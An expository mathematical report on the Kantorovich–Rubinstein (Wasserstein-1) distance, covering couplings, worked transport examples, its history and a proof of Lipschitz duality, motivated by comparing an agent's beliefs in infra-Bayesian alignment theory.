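# The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance and Lipschitz duality for comparing beliefs

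## When two beliefs count as close

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers more often call it the Wasserstein-1 distance or the earth mover's distance. It has two equivalent definitions. In the first, one distribution is a pile of sand of total weight one, and the other is the shape the pile should end up in. The KR distance is the least work (weight times distance carried) needed to move the sand into that shape. The second definition uses functions whose values at any two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between those outcomes. The KR distance is the largest difference between such a function's averages under the two distributions.

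A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein shows that the two numbers are equal. Thickstun explains in *Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality* that this equality makes the Wasserstein GAN, a method for training generative models, workable, because the least-work form is intractable there and the form with functions gives a usable training objective. Alignment theorists use the distance to define when an agent's picture of the world is close to the world, since the more obvious definitions give bad answers.

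### Spaces, beliefs and functions

A metric space is a set X with a distance d(x, y) between any two of its points. The distance is zero exactly when x = y, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a route through a third point. The interval from 0 to 1, with d(x, y) = |x − y|, is a simple example.

A metric space is compact when every infinite sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact. It stops being compact if we remove the point 0, because the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, … converges to 0, which is no longer in the space. The real line is not compact either, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges. Theorists like compact spaces because a continuous function on one always attains a maximum and a minimum, which ensures that a "best policy" or "worst case" defined by such a function exists.

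A belief is a probability distribution on X, and ΔX is the set of all of them. The simplest belief is a point mass, which puts all the probability on one point. The expectation of a function f under a belief μ, written E_μ[f], is the average of f weighted by the probabilities. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and f is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, the expectation is 0.6. Under a point mass at x, the expectation is f(x).

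A function f is continuous if f(y) approaches f(x) whenever y approaches x. The Lipschitz condition is stricter. It requires a constant K such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·d(x, y) for all x and y. If K = 1 works, f is 1-Lipschitz, and the second definition of the KR distance uses these functions. On the interval from 0 to 1, f(x) = x is 1-Lipschitz. The function x² is 2-Lipschitz, because |x² − y²| = (x + y)|x − y| and x + y is at most 2. The square root is continuous but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without bound near 0.

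### Total variation and weak convergence

One way to compare two beliefs is by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 are 0.1 apart. A fair die and a die that never shows a six, with its other faces equally likely, are 1/6 apart, because a six has probability 1/6 on the first die and 0 on the second.

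This definition does not use d. The omission is harmless when there are finitely many outcomes, all equally far apart, but it causes serious problems on the interval. The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on get closer and closer to 1, but each is at total variation distance 1, the largest possible value, from the point mass at 1. This is because the event "the outcome is exactly 1" has probability zero under every belief in the sequence and probability one under the point mass at 1. A point mass at 0.2 is exactly as far away. Similarly, the uniform belief on the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 is at total variation distance 1 from the uniform belief on the whole interval however large N becomes, even though a fine grid is an excellent substitute for the interval for most purposes.

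Weak convergence fixes this. A sequence of beliefs μ₁, μ₂, … converges weakly to μ when E_{μₙ}[f] tends to E_μ[f] for every bounded continuous f. For the point masses, this only requires f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), … to approach f(1), which they do because f is continuous. Under weak convergence, the expected value of a discontinuous payoff, such as a prize won only if the outcome is exactly 1, need not converge.

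Weak convergence is also a yes-or-no property of a whole sequence, so it doesn't measure how far apart two particular beliefs are. The KR distance does. For example, turning a point mass at 0.99 into a point mass at 1 means moving all the mass by 0.01, so the KR distance between them is 0.01. On a compact space, the KR distance between the beliefs in a sequence and a limit belief shrinks to zero exactly when the sequence converges weakly to that limit, though this requires a proof.

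### Beliefs about histories

Alignment theory mostly deals with beliefs about everything that could happen to an agent, which is a larger space than an interval. Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, uses the example of a bird in front of three levers. At each time step the bird steps on a lever (its action) and either gets seeds or doesn't (its observation). An environment is a rule that specifies the probability of each next observation, given the past and the current action. In Gelb's example the levers yield seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 regardless of the past, but an environment can in general depend on the whole past. A policy is a rule that specifies the probability of each next action, given the past.

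Together the two rules assign a probability to every finite course of events, by multiplication. If the bird begins by tossing a fair coin between levers 1 and 2, the opening "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Let the process run forever and the result is a belief over histories, where a history is an infinite sequence of actions and observations. (Gelb keeps the word "history" for finite sequences and calls the infinite ones "destinies".)

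The history metric defines the distance between two of these histories as γ^t, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and t is the first step at which they differ, counting from 0. With γ = 1/2, histories that differ at the first step are at distance 1, and histories that share exactly their first ten steps are about 0.001 apart.

When there are finitely many possible actions and observations, the space of histories is compact, because every infinite sequence of histories has a subsequence that converges to a history. In any such sequence, infinitely many histories start with the same action–observation pair, since there are only finitely many pairs. Infinitely many of those also share the same second pair, and so on for every later step. These shared pairs form a single history. We can then build the subsequence by choosing, for each n, a history that matches this one for the first n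 steps and comes later in the original sequence than the previous choice. The distance between the chosen histories and the shared one goes to zero. If there are infinitely many possible observations, the argument fails at the first step. Histories that each start with a different observation are all at distance 1 from one another, so no subsequence of them converges.

The problem with total variation recurs here, and it matters more for agents. Suppose that, under a fixed deterministic policy, one environment produces the observation 0 forever, while another produces 0 until step one million and 1 from then on. No agent could tell them apart before step one million. Their total variation distance is still 1, because the event "the observation at step one million is 1" is impossible in the first environment and certain in the second. The distance would also be 1 if the switch came at step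 one billion.

The beliefs are point masses on two histories that first differ at step one million, so the KR distance between them is γ^1,000,000. This is less than 10^−400 for γ = 0.999 but about 0.9 for γ = 0.9999999. Whether a million steps counts as "very late" therefore depends on γ, which the theorist chooses. For any fixed choice of γ, the distance goes to zero as the switch moves later.

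### Why the exact world is never among the hypotheses

The learning-theoretic agenda, an alignment research programme begun by Vanessa Kosoy, needs a measure of how close two beliefs are because it has to recognise more than exact matches. One of its broad aims is to prove theorems about how an AI will behave over time in an environment it does not know. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) surveys the programme's problems and results.

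Classical theorems of this sort begin with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses about the environment, and assume that it gives the true environment positive probability. The prior then contains a grain of truth, and the setting is realizable. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions along the policy it actually follows converge to the truth. Without it, the predictions may or may not be useful, as two examples in Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* show. In both, an agent assumes that it is watching independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely, but the sequence is deterministic. If the sequence alternates between heads and tails, the agent's probability of heads settles at 1/2, which Gelb counts as a reasonable approximation. If it runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent's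 estimate swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and at the end of each run it favours the side that just came up, right before the other side begins a run twice as long.

In the alternating case, "reasonable" means that the long-run frequency is right, not that the two beliefs are close in the KR distance. The fair-coin belief first departs from the alternating sequence at step t with probability 1/2^(t+1). Since all its probability must be moved to a single history, the KR distance is the expected value of γ^t, which is 1/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.9, this is about 0.91, where the maximum is 1. Anyone who calls a hypothesis close enough therefore has to specify the sense of closeness, and the KR distance is only one option.

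Appel and Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argue that a designer of a general AI has no hope of including the truth by choosing a richer set of hypotheses. The environment is the entire world, which contains the AI itself and may contain other agents that are even more complex. Any hypothesis that described such a world perfectly would be too hard for a learning algorithm to compute.

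A commenter on Gelb's post questioned the link between complexity and learning, using an example with just two hypotheses about an unknown function on graphs. Under the first, the function returns the size of the largest clique (a set of vertices all joined to one another). Under the second, it returns the size of the largest independent set (a set with no two vertices joined). Both are intractable to compute in general, yet a learner that can choose its queries needs only one to tell them apart. It can ask about a graph in which every vertex is joined to every other, for which the first answer is the number of vertices and the second is 1. So a learner can identify the truth without being able to simulate it. The respondent conceded the example but called it contrived, and found it extremely implausible that a set of hypotheses that people can write down in practice, and that an agent can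 feasibly learn, would also contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, and it is the claim the motivation needs.

If a learner's hypotheses never include the exact truth, a theory of learning has to work with approximation, and total variation is the wrong standard for it. Over infinite histories, a hypothesis close to the truth in total variation must get the probability of every event nearly right, including events that depend on the whole remote future. Weak convergence requires accurate predictions over some long stretch, which must lengthen as the hypotheses improve.

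The other way to handle a world too complex to model is to stop requiring each hypothesis to specify every probability. A hypothesis can instead be a credal set, which is a closed convex set of beliefs. This means it contains every mixture of its members and the limit of every convergent sequence of them. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red and black, and we know only that at most 25 are red. The matching credal set contains every belief that gives red a probability between 0 and 1/4, with no weighting among them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Appel and Kosoy give the example of the hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0. Its credal set contains every belief in which those bits are certain to be 0, so the hypothesis can be true even if no computer could predict the remaining bits.

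Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's theory of learning and decision based on credal sets. They now recommend Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers over their own introduction. An infra-Bayesian agent picks the policy whose worst expected result over the set is best. The full theory replaces credal sets with infradistributions, which include extra weights and constants so that the agent's choices after an observation agree with its earlier plans.

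Gelb illustrates the decision rule with a bet on two yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 probability that the answer is "yes". A very good predictor, Omega, chooses which one to ask. A right answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the agent may decline. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that his answers have no influence on the truth, so he sees the bet as slightly in his favour and takes it. But he is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. He therefore loses an average of about 48 cents a round (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1). Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, also gives the answers even odds but makes no assumption about how Omega picks the question. She declines because her expected result from betting is negative in the worst case, while declining guarantees zero.

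*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian agent, limited to stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, the agent had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy) than classical learners. With finitely many outcomes, the choice of distance hardly matters, because the same sequences of beliefs converge in total variation and in the KR distance. Over infinite histories, a sequence can converge in the KR distance but not in total variation.

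## The distance as the cost of moving probability

A plan for moving the sand specifies, for every pair of points, how much sand goes from the first to the second. Since the sand has total weight one, the plan is itself a probability distribution on pairs of points.

A coupling of two beliefs μ and ν is a joint distribution π on pairs (x, y) whose marginals are μ and ν. In symbols, π(A × X) = μ(A) and π(X × B) = ν(B) for all events A and B. If we read π as a transport plan, π(A × B) is the amount of sand that starts in A and ends in B. The two conditions ensure that the plan uses up exactly the pile μ and builds exactly the shape ν. The KR distance is the greatest lower bound on the expected distance between paired points:

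W₁(μ, ν) = inf E_π[d(x, y)], over all couplings π of μ and ν.

A coupling always exists, because we can draw x from μ and y from ν independently. That plan spreads the sand from each starting point over the whole target shape, so it usually moves sand farther than necessary.

A plan may split the sand at a single point and send it to several places. Thorpe (2018), in *Introduction to Optimal Transport*, gives an example where splitting is necessary. Let μ be a point mass, and let ν put probability 1/2 on each of two points. A rule that sends each point to one destination would send all the sand to one place, so it cannot turn μ into ν.

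### An example on three points

Let X consist of the points 0, 1 and 2, with d(x, y) = |x − y|. Let μ give them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let ν give them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A coupling is then a three-by-three table of non-negative numbers whose rows add up to μ and whose columns add up to ν. The direct plan moves 0.3 from point 0 to point 2 and leaves everything else in place:

| | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | total (μ) |
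|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| from 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| from 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| total (ν) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

This plan moves the sand an average distance of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and no plan has a smaller average. The average position is 0.7 under μ and 1.3 under ν, and shifting it by 0.6 requires moving the sand at least 0.6 on average. This argument uses only the expectation of f(x) = x. Any other 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound in the same way, and the second definition of the distance is based on these bounds.

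A relay plan that moves 0.3 from 0 to 1 and another 0.3 from 1 to 2 costs 0.6, the same as the direct plan, so the minimum-cost plan need not be unique. The independent coupling costs more, at 1.0.

If the distance between any two different points is 1, the cost of a plan is the amount of sand it moves, which is 0.3 for the direct plan and 0.6 for the relay plan. The direct plan is still optimal, because every plan must move at least 0.3 away from point 0. Its cost equals the total variation distance between μ and ν, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The event "the outcome is 0" has this largest difference, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2.

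The KR distance always equals the total variation distance when all distinct points are distance 1 apart. For any event A and any coupling, μ(A) − ν(A) is at most the probability that x lies in A and y does not, and so at most the probability that x and y differ. Every plan therefore moves an amount of probability at least equal to the total variation distance, and a plan that leaves in place all the probability the two beliefs share moves exactly that amount.

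Some sources differ from this report by a factor of two. Villani's *Optimal transport, old and new* (2006) defines total variation as twice the quantity used here. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) equates the transport cost with the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.6 in the example, but the correct cost is half that sum.

With finitely many points, finding a minimum-cost plan is a linear programme, because the cost and the constraints are linear. The example has nine unknowns, one for each cell of the table, and standard software handles much larger cases.

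### Why a cheapest plan exists

On an infinite space, the costs of a sequence of plans could approach a value that no plan reaches. This does happen if we forbid splitting. In an example of Villani's, the sand lies evenly along a vertical segment in the plane, and we want half of it on a parallel segment one unit to the left and half on one a unit to the right. The best plan splits the sand at every height and sends the halves straight left and right, at cost 1. A rule with a single destination per point can get close to this. It cuts the segment into thin strips, sends them alternately left and right, and stretches each to twice its length to fill the gaps. Thinner strips bring the cost closer to 1, but the stretching always adds something. (Villani uses the squared distance as the cost, but the example works for the plain distance too.)

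Couplings don't have this problem when X is compact. The space of pairs X × X is then also compact, so by Prokhorov's theorem every sequence of beliefs on it has a weakly convergent subsequence. In particular, if π₁, π₂, … are couplings of μ and ν whose costs approach the infimum, some subsequence converges weakly to a limit π.

We first check that π is a coupling of μ and ν. For any continuous function f on X, the expectation of f(x) is E_μ[f] under every πₙ, so it is also E_μ[f] under π. The expectations of continuous functions determine a belief, so the first marginal of π is μ. The same argument with f(y) shows that the second marginal is ν.

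Because the distance d is bounded and continuous on X × X, weak convergence implies that E_πₙ[d] tends to E_π[d]. The cost of π is therefore the infimum, so π is an optimal plan. Kantorovich (1942), in *On the Translocation of Masses*, settles the existence of an optimal plan in one sentence by noting that the set of plans is compact.

Villani proves that a least-cost plan exists on every complete separable metric space, such as the real line. On such a space the least cost can be infinite. Suppose ν gives the number 2^k probability 1/2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …. Moving a point mass at 0 to ν costs 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Villani therefore restricts the distance to beliefs under which the expected distance to some fixed point is finite. Every belief on a compact space meets this condition, because no two points are further apart than the space's diameter, which is finite.

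### Gluing two plans together

The KR distance is itself a metric on the set ΔX of beliefs. It is symmetric because reversing a plan leaves its expected distance unchanged. The distance from a belief to itself is zero because we can leave all the probability where it is. Conversely, suppose W₁(μ, ν) = 0. Because there is a plan that minimizes expected distance, that plan has expected distance zero. Under it, x and y are equal with probability one, so μ and ν are the same belief.

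The triangle inequality takes more work. Given beliefs μ, ν and ρ, we want to show that W₁(μ, ρ) ≤ W₁(μ, ν) + W₁(ν, ρ). Let α be a cheapest plan from μ to ν and β a cheapest plan from ν to ρ. Carrying out α and then β certainly turns μ into ρ, but neither plan specifies which of the grains that arrive at y should go on to which z. The simplest choice is to mix them. Every onward shipment from y then contains grains from each origin in the same proportions. With finitely many points, this gives a joint distribution on triples,

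π(x, y, z) = α(x, y) · β(y, z) / ν(y),

where we leave out any y with ν(y) = 0. Summing over z gives back α, and summing over x gives back β. The pair (x, z) is therefore a coupling of μ and ρ. Since d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) for every triple, its expected cost is at most the cost of α plus the cost of β. A cheapest plan from μ to ρ can only do better, which proves the inequality.

In the three-point example, let ρ give the points probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. We can get from ν to ρ by moving 0.2 from point 2 to point 1, at a cost of 0.2. After the direct plan, the 0.5 at point 2 consists of 0.3 that came from point 0 and 0.2 that was already there. Two fifths of each part moves to point 1. The combined plan takes 0.12 from 0 to 1, 0.18 from 0 to 2 and 0.08 from 2 to 1, at a cost of 0.56. This is less than 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 because the combined plan moves 0.12 directly from 0 to 1, while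 the separate plans move it to 2 and then back to 1. It is still more than W₁(μ, ρ) = 0.4.

The same construction works on infinite spaces, with conditional probabilities in place of the division by ν(y). Villani calls the general statement the gluing lemma and traces it to Vorob'ev's 1962 result for finite sets.

### Points inside the space of beliefs

If μ is a point mass at x, there is only one coupling of μ and ν, because all the probability starts at x and ν fixes where it ends. The distance between μ and ν is then the expected distance from x to a point drawn from ν. If ν is also a point mass, at y, this distance is d(x, y). The map that takes each point to its point mass therefore preserves distances, so ΔX contains an exact copy of X.

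In *Kantorovich metric*, Vershik repeats the step from X to ΔX. When X is compact, ΔX with the KR distance is also a compact metric space, so we can apply the definition to beliefs about beliefs, then to beliefs about those, and so on. Each space in the sequence contains a copy of every earlier one, with distances preserved.

Total variation also copies X into ΔX, but it sets the distance between any two different points to 1. Beliefs that spread their probability out are also at distance 1 if they are disjoint. Tay (2024), in *A Prelude on the Wasserstein Metric*, considers a belief spread evenly over an interval of length 10⁻⁸ and two copies of it, one shifted right by 10⁻⁸ and the other by 500. The area between the original's density curve and each copy's is 2, the maximum possible. This area is twice the total variation distance. The KR distances from the original to the copies are 10⁻⁸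 and 500.

### The formula on the line

For beliefs on the real line, we can compute the distance without searching for a plan. Let F(t) be the probability that μ gives to outcomes of at most t, and let G(t) be the same for ν. These are the cumulative distribution functions. The KR distance is the area between their graphs:

W₁(μ, ν) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt.

This follows from counting the sand that crosses each point t. A grain that goes from x to y crosses every point between them, a stretch of length |x − y|, so the cost of a plan is the amount of sand that crosses t in either direction, integrated over all t. The sand at or to the left of t weighs F(t) at the start and G(t) at the end, so at least |F(t) − G(t)| has to cross t. The area between F and G is therefore a lower bound on the cost of every plan. A plan that keeps the sand in order, with the leftmost sand going to the leftmost destinations,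 reaches this bound because all the sand that crosses a given t goes the same way. Two grains that crossed t in opposite directions would have swapped their order.

In the three-point example, F is 0.5 between 0 and 1 and 0.8 between 1 and 2, while G is 0.2 and 0.5 on the same intervals. The gap is 0.3 over a total length of 2, so the distance is 0.6, as before. The relay plan is the one that keeps the order.

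The formula also bounds the distance between the two uniform beliefs in the earlier example, one on the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 and the other on the whole interval. Their cumulative distribution functions never differ by more than 1/(N + 1), so their KR distance is at most 1/(N + 1), which is 0.01 for a grid of 100 points.

Vershik knows of no explicit formula for the distance in the plane or in higher dimensions. The space of histories has one because histories branch like a tree.

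### Where the distance and its names come from

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move earth from an excavation to an embankment at the lowest total cost. He calculated this cost by multiplying each particle of earth by the distance it travels and adding the results, in a passage reproduced in the slides of a *Stanislaw Lojasiewicz Lecture*. Monge gave each particle a single destination, which made the problem very hard. According to Thorpe, the first correct proof that an optimal assignment of destinations exists for Monge's cost came in 1999 and required extra assumptions. An earlier proof, from 1979, contained a mistake.

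Kantorovich's 1942 note allows the mass to split and works on any compact metric space. It gives two applications, assigning railway shipments from producers to consumers and levelling a piece of land. Near the end, Kantorovich proposes the least work as a metric on mass distributions, remarking that this choice "seems to be, in a sense, the most natural for this space". According to Vershik, Kantorovich connected his problem with Monge's only in a later note. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Wasserstein metric* dates Kantorovich's metric to 1940 and cites an earlier paper of his on extremal problems. The 1942 note describes the metric as something that would be interesting to study, which fits a date of 1942 better.

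Kantorovich and his student Gennadii Rubinstein (or Rubinshtein) returned to the idea in *On a functional space and certain extremum problems* (1957) and a second paper in 1958. In *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007), Vershik recalls Rubinstein telling him in the spring of 1957 that he had finally understood how to turn the transport cost into a norm on measures, with Lipschitz functions as the dual objects. The name "Kantorovich–Rubinstein" comes from this work.

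The more common name, "Wasserstein distance", comes from Vaserstein, who introduced the same distance in *Markov Processes over Denumerable Products of Spaces, Describing Large Systems of Automata* (1969) while looking for a criterion for when a random process has only one stationary distribution. Roland Dobrushin called it the "Vasershtein distance" in 1970. English-speaking authors changed the spelling to "Wasserstein", which is why the usual symbol is W. In *My name in books*, Vaserstein gives "Vaserstein" as his official spelling since 1978.

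Others reached the distance independently. Corrado Gini had defined it for discrete distributions on the line by 1914, and Vershik counts about a dozen names in all. Donald Ornstein rediscovered it in the early 1970s while studying when a stationary random process with finitely many states is, up to a reversible recoding, a sequence of independent draws. In Vershik's formulation of the answer, we pick two pasts at random and compare the beliefs they lead to about the next n steps. The distance between two sequences of n steps is the fraction of places where they differ. The recoding exists exactly when the average KR distance between the two beliefs goes to zero as n grows. Vershik adds that the theorem is false in general if we use total variation instead.

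## The duality theorem and Lipschitz test functions

Every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound on the cost of a plan, and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that one of them always gives the exact cost. For any two beliefs μ and ν on a compact metric space,

W₁(μ, ν) = max (E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]), over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

Adding a constant to f changes both expectations equally, so only the differences between f's values matter. Replacing f by −f reverses the sign of the difference in expectations, so the distance is the same whichever belief comes first.

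Half of the theorem takes two lines. For any 1-Lipschitz f and any coupling π of μ and ν,

E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] = E_π[f(x) − f(y)]

≤ E_π[d(x, y)].

The first line holds because, under π, x has distribution μ and y has distribution ν. The second follows from the Lipschitz condition. In the three-point example, with μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and ν = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the function f(x) = −x shows that every plan has a transport cost of at least 0.6.

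The other half of the theorem is that the supremum of these lower bounds equals the least transport cost. The proof starts with the case of finitely many points, where a system of dual prices gives the best bound.

### Prices for moving the sand

Let the points be x₁, …, xₙ, and write d_ij for the distance from x_i to x_j. A plan is a table of numbers π_ij ≥ 0 whose row totals are μ_i and whose column totals are ν_j. The transport problem is to minimise Σ d_ij π_ij over all plans, which is a linear programme.

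To derive its dual, we drop the conditions on the totals and penalise violations instead, with a multiplier φ_i for each row and ψ_j for each column:

Σ d_ij π_ij + Σ φ_i (μ_i − Σ_j π_ij) + Σ ψ_j (ν_j − Σ_i π_ij).

Suppose we choose the table to make this expression small, and an opponent then chooses the multipliers to make it large. The penalties vanish if our totals are right, but if any total is wrong, the opponent can make the expression as large as they like. Our best choice is therefore a plan with the least cost, and the expression then equals that cost.

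Now let the opponent go first. Collecting the terms that contain π_ij turns the expression into

Σ φ_i μ_i + Σ ψ_j ν_j + Σ (d_ij − φ_i − ψ_j) π_ij.

If φ_i + ψ_j exceeds d_ij for some pair, we can drive the expression to minus infinity by adding mass to that cell. Otherwise an empty table minimises it, leaving only the first two sums. The opponent's problem, the dual, is therefore to maximise Σ φ_i μ_i + Σ ψ_j ν_j subject to φ_i + ψ_j ≤ d_ij for all i and j. Mathematicians call φ and ψ potentials.

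The potentials can also be interpreted as prices, a reading Thorpe credits to Caffarelli. Nenna (2021), in *Monge and Kantorovich problems*, applies it to a company that needs sand moved from quarries to building sites. A contractor offers to do the work, charging φ_i to load a unit of sand at x_i and ψ_j to unload a unit at x_j. The company will refuse if φ_i + ψ_j is more than d_ij for any pair, because it could move that sand more cheaply itself. For any plan π, the total bill equals Σ (φ_i + ψ_j) π_ij, so under acceptable prices it is at most the cost of π.

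The contractor can in fact charge as much as the cheapest plan costs. This is an instance of the duality theorem for linear programmes, and a geometric argument proves it. Let W be the least cost and let ε be any positive number. Each table of non-negative numbers, whether or not its totals are right, has a list of row totals r, a list of column totals s and a cost. Let K be the set of all triples (r, s, t) where t is at least the cost of some table with those totals. K is a closed convex cone, and the triple (μ, ν, W − ε) lies outside it because no plan is that cheap. A hyperplane through the origin therefore separates the two. In other words, there are numbers a_i, b_j and c such that

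Σ a_i r_i + Σ b_j s_j + c·t ≤ 0 for every (r, s, t) in K, but

Σ a_i μ_i + Σ b_j ν_j + c·(W − ε) > 0.

Since t can be arbitrarily large, c is not positive. If c were zero, applying the first inequality to a table with a single 1 in cell (i, j) would give a_i + b_j ≤ 0 for every pair. Averaging over any plan would give Σ a_i μ_i + Σ b_j ν_j ≤ 0, which contradicts the second inequality. So c is negative, and we can rescale all the numbers to make it −1. The table with a single 1 now gives a_i + b_j ≤ d_ij, so the a_i and b_j are acceptable prices. By the second inequality, their bill is above W − ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the least upper bound on acceptable bills is W.

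### From two potentials to one function

The argument so far works for any table of costs d. When d is a metric, we can replace the two potentials with a single 1-Lipschitz function without lowering the dual objective.

Given acceptable prices φ and ψ, define

f(x) = min over y of (d(x, y) − ψ(y)).

This is the highest loading price at x that the company would accept, given the unloading prices ψ. For a general cost c(x, y), the same formula with c in place of d defines the c-transform of ψ. Three facts complete the step:

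- φ(x) ≤ f(x) for every x, because φ is acceptable.
- f is 1-Lipschitz. By the triangle inequality, d(x, y) − ψ(y) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, y) − ψ(y). Taking the minimum over y gives f(x) ≤ d(x, x′) + f(x′), and we can exchange x and x′.
- ψ(x) ≤ −f(x), because choosing y = x in the definition gives f(x) ≤ d(x, x) − ψ(x) = −ψ(x).

Together these give E_μ[φ] + E_ν[ψ] ≤ E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]. The prices f for loading and −f for unloading are also acceptable, since f(x) − f(y) ≤ d(x, y), so the contractor loses nothing by charging these prices.

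In the three-point example, suppose the loading prices at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, −1.5 and −2, and the unloading prices are 0, 0.5 and 2. (A negative price is a payment to the company.) These prices are acceptable, and the bill is −0.85 + 1.15 = 0.3. The formula gives f = (0, −1, −2), so the contractor can raise the loading price at point 1 from −1.5 to −1, bringing the bill to 0.45. Replacing ψ by −f = (0, 1, 2) then raises the unloading price at point 1 from 0.5 to 1 and brings the bill to 0.6, the least cost. The step reaches the optimum here because the other prices were already right, but in general it only guarantees that the bill does not fall.

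The step fails for costs that violate the triangle inequality, such as the squared distance on the interval from 0 to 1. A single function f would have to satisfy f(x) − f(y) ≤ |x − y|² for all x and y. If we divide the interval into n equal parts, f can change by at most 1/n² across each part, and so by at most 1/n in total. Since n can be as large as we like, f(0) = f(1), and the same argument applies between any other two points. Only constant functions satisfy the condition, and they give the useless lower bound of zero, so we need both potentials for the squared distance.

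### From finite sets to compact spaces

Chizat (2021), in *Optimality Conditions and Consequences*, extends duality from finite sets to compact spaces for any continuous cost by taking limits of plans and potentials. When the cost is d, the triangle inequality for W₁ gives a shorter argument.

Let ε be positive. Because X is compact, we can cut it into finitely many pieces of diameter at most ε and choose a point x_i in each. Let μ′ be the belief we get from μ by moving all the probability in each piece to its chosen point, and define ν′ from ν in the same way. No probability moves farther than ε in either case, so W₁(μ, ν) ≤ W₁(μ′, ν′) + 2ε.

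Both new beliefs live on a finite set. By the finite case, there is a 1-Lipschitz function f on the chosen points for which E_μ′[f] − E_ν′[f] is more than W₁(μ′, ν′) − ε. We can extend f to the whole of X by setting

f(x) = min over i of (f(x_i) + d(x, x_i)).

The extension is 1-Lipschitz and keeps its old values at the chosen points. Moving probability by at most ε changes the expectation of f by at most ε, so

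E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] ≥ E_μ′[f] − E_ν′[f] − 2ε ≥ W₁(μ, ν) − 5ε.

Since ε was arbitrary, 1-Lipschitz functions give lower bounds as close to W₁(μ, ν) as we like.

Thorpe instead proves the compact case in one step with the Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem. Under a mild continuity condition, this theorem turns minimising the sum of two convex functions, Θ and Ξ, into a maximisation over continuous linear functionals. Thorpe applies it to continuous functions u on X × X. Θ(u) is 0 if u(x, y) ≥ −d(x, y) everywhere, and infinity otherwise. Ξ(u) is E_μ[φ] + E_ν[ψ] if u has the form φ(x) + ψ(y), and infinity otherwise. Minimising Θ + Ξ is then the problem of finding the best prices, with the signs reversed. The linear functionals correspond to signed measures on X × X, and only the couplings of μ and ν give a finite value, so the maximisation is the transport problem, also with its sign reversed.

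Chizat describes this kind of proof as quick, but warns that the conclusion can seem unexpected to readers who don't know the theory. The method does adapt well, and *Mutually c-Conjugate Potentials in Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2026) uses it for plans that couple any finite number of beliefs at once.

### A best function exists

Approximation does not establish whether any single function reaches the distance exactly. The Arzelà–Ascoli theorem settles this question. It guarantees that a sequence of functions on a compact space has a uniformly convergent subsequence if all the functions share a bound on their values and a bound on how fast they can vary. Uniform convergence means that the largest gap between the functions and their limit goes to zero.

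By duality, there is a sequence of 1-Lipschitz functions for which the difference in expectations approaches W₁(μ, ν). Subtracting a constant from each function makes it zero at a fixed point x₀ and leaves the difference in expectations unchanged. Its value at x then lies between −d(x, x₀) and d(x, x₀), so the diameter of X bounds all the functions. Because X is compact and the functions are all 1-Lipschitz, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem gives a subsequence that converges uniformly to some f. This f also satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y), and the expectations converge to those of f, so f attains the maximum.

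### Full slope along every shipment

For any plan π and any 1-Lipschitz f, the gap between the plan's cost and the lower bound from f is

E_π[d(x, y)] − (E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]) = E_π[d(x, y) − (f(x) − f(y))].

The quantity inside the last expectation is never negative. If π is an optimal plan and f an optimal function, the gap is zero, so f(x) − f(y) = d(x, y) with probability one under π. This means that f decreases as much as the Lipschitz condition allows from x to y for almost every pair the plan connects. Conversely, if a plan and a 1-Lipschitz function satisfy this equality with probability one, the gap is zero and both are optimal. This equivalence appears as the Kantorovich optimality criterion in *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023).

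In the example, f(x) = −x falls at the maximum allowed rate from left to right, so the optimal plans are exactly those that never move sand to the left. These include both the direct plan and the relay plan. The formula also gives the gap between any other plan's cost and the minimum. Only sand that moves left adds to this gap, and it adds twice the distance it travels. The independent coupling moves sand to the left by an average of 0.2, so it should cost 0.4 more than the minimum, which matches its actual cost of 1.0.

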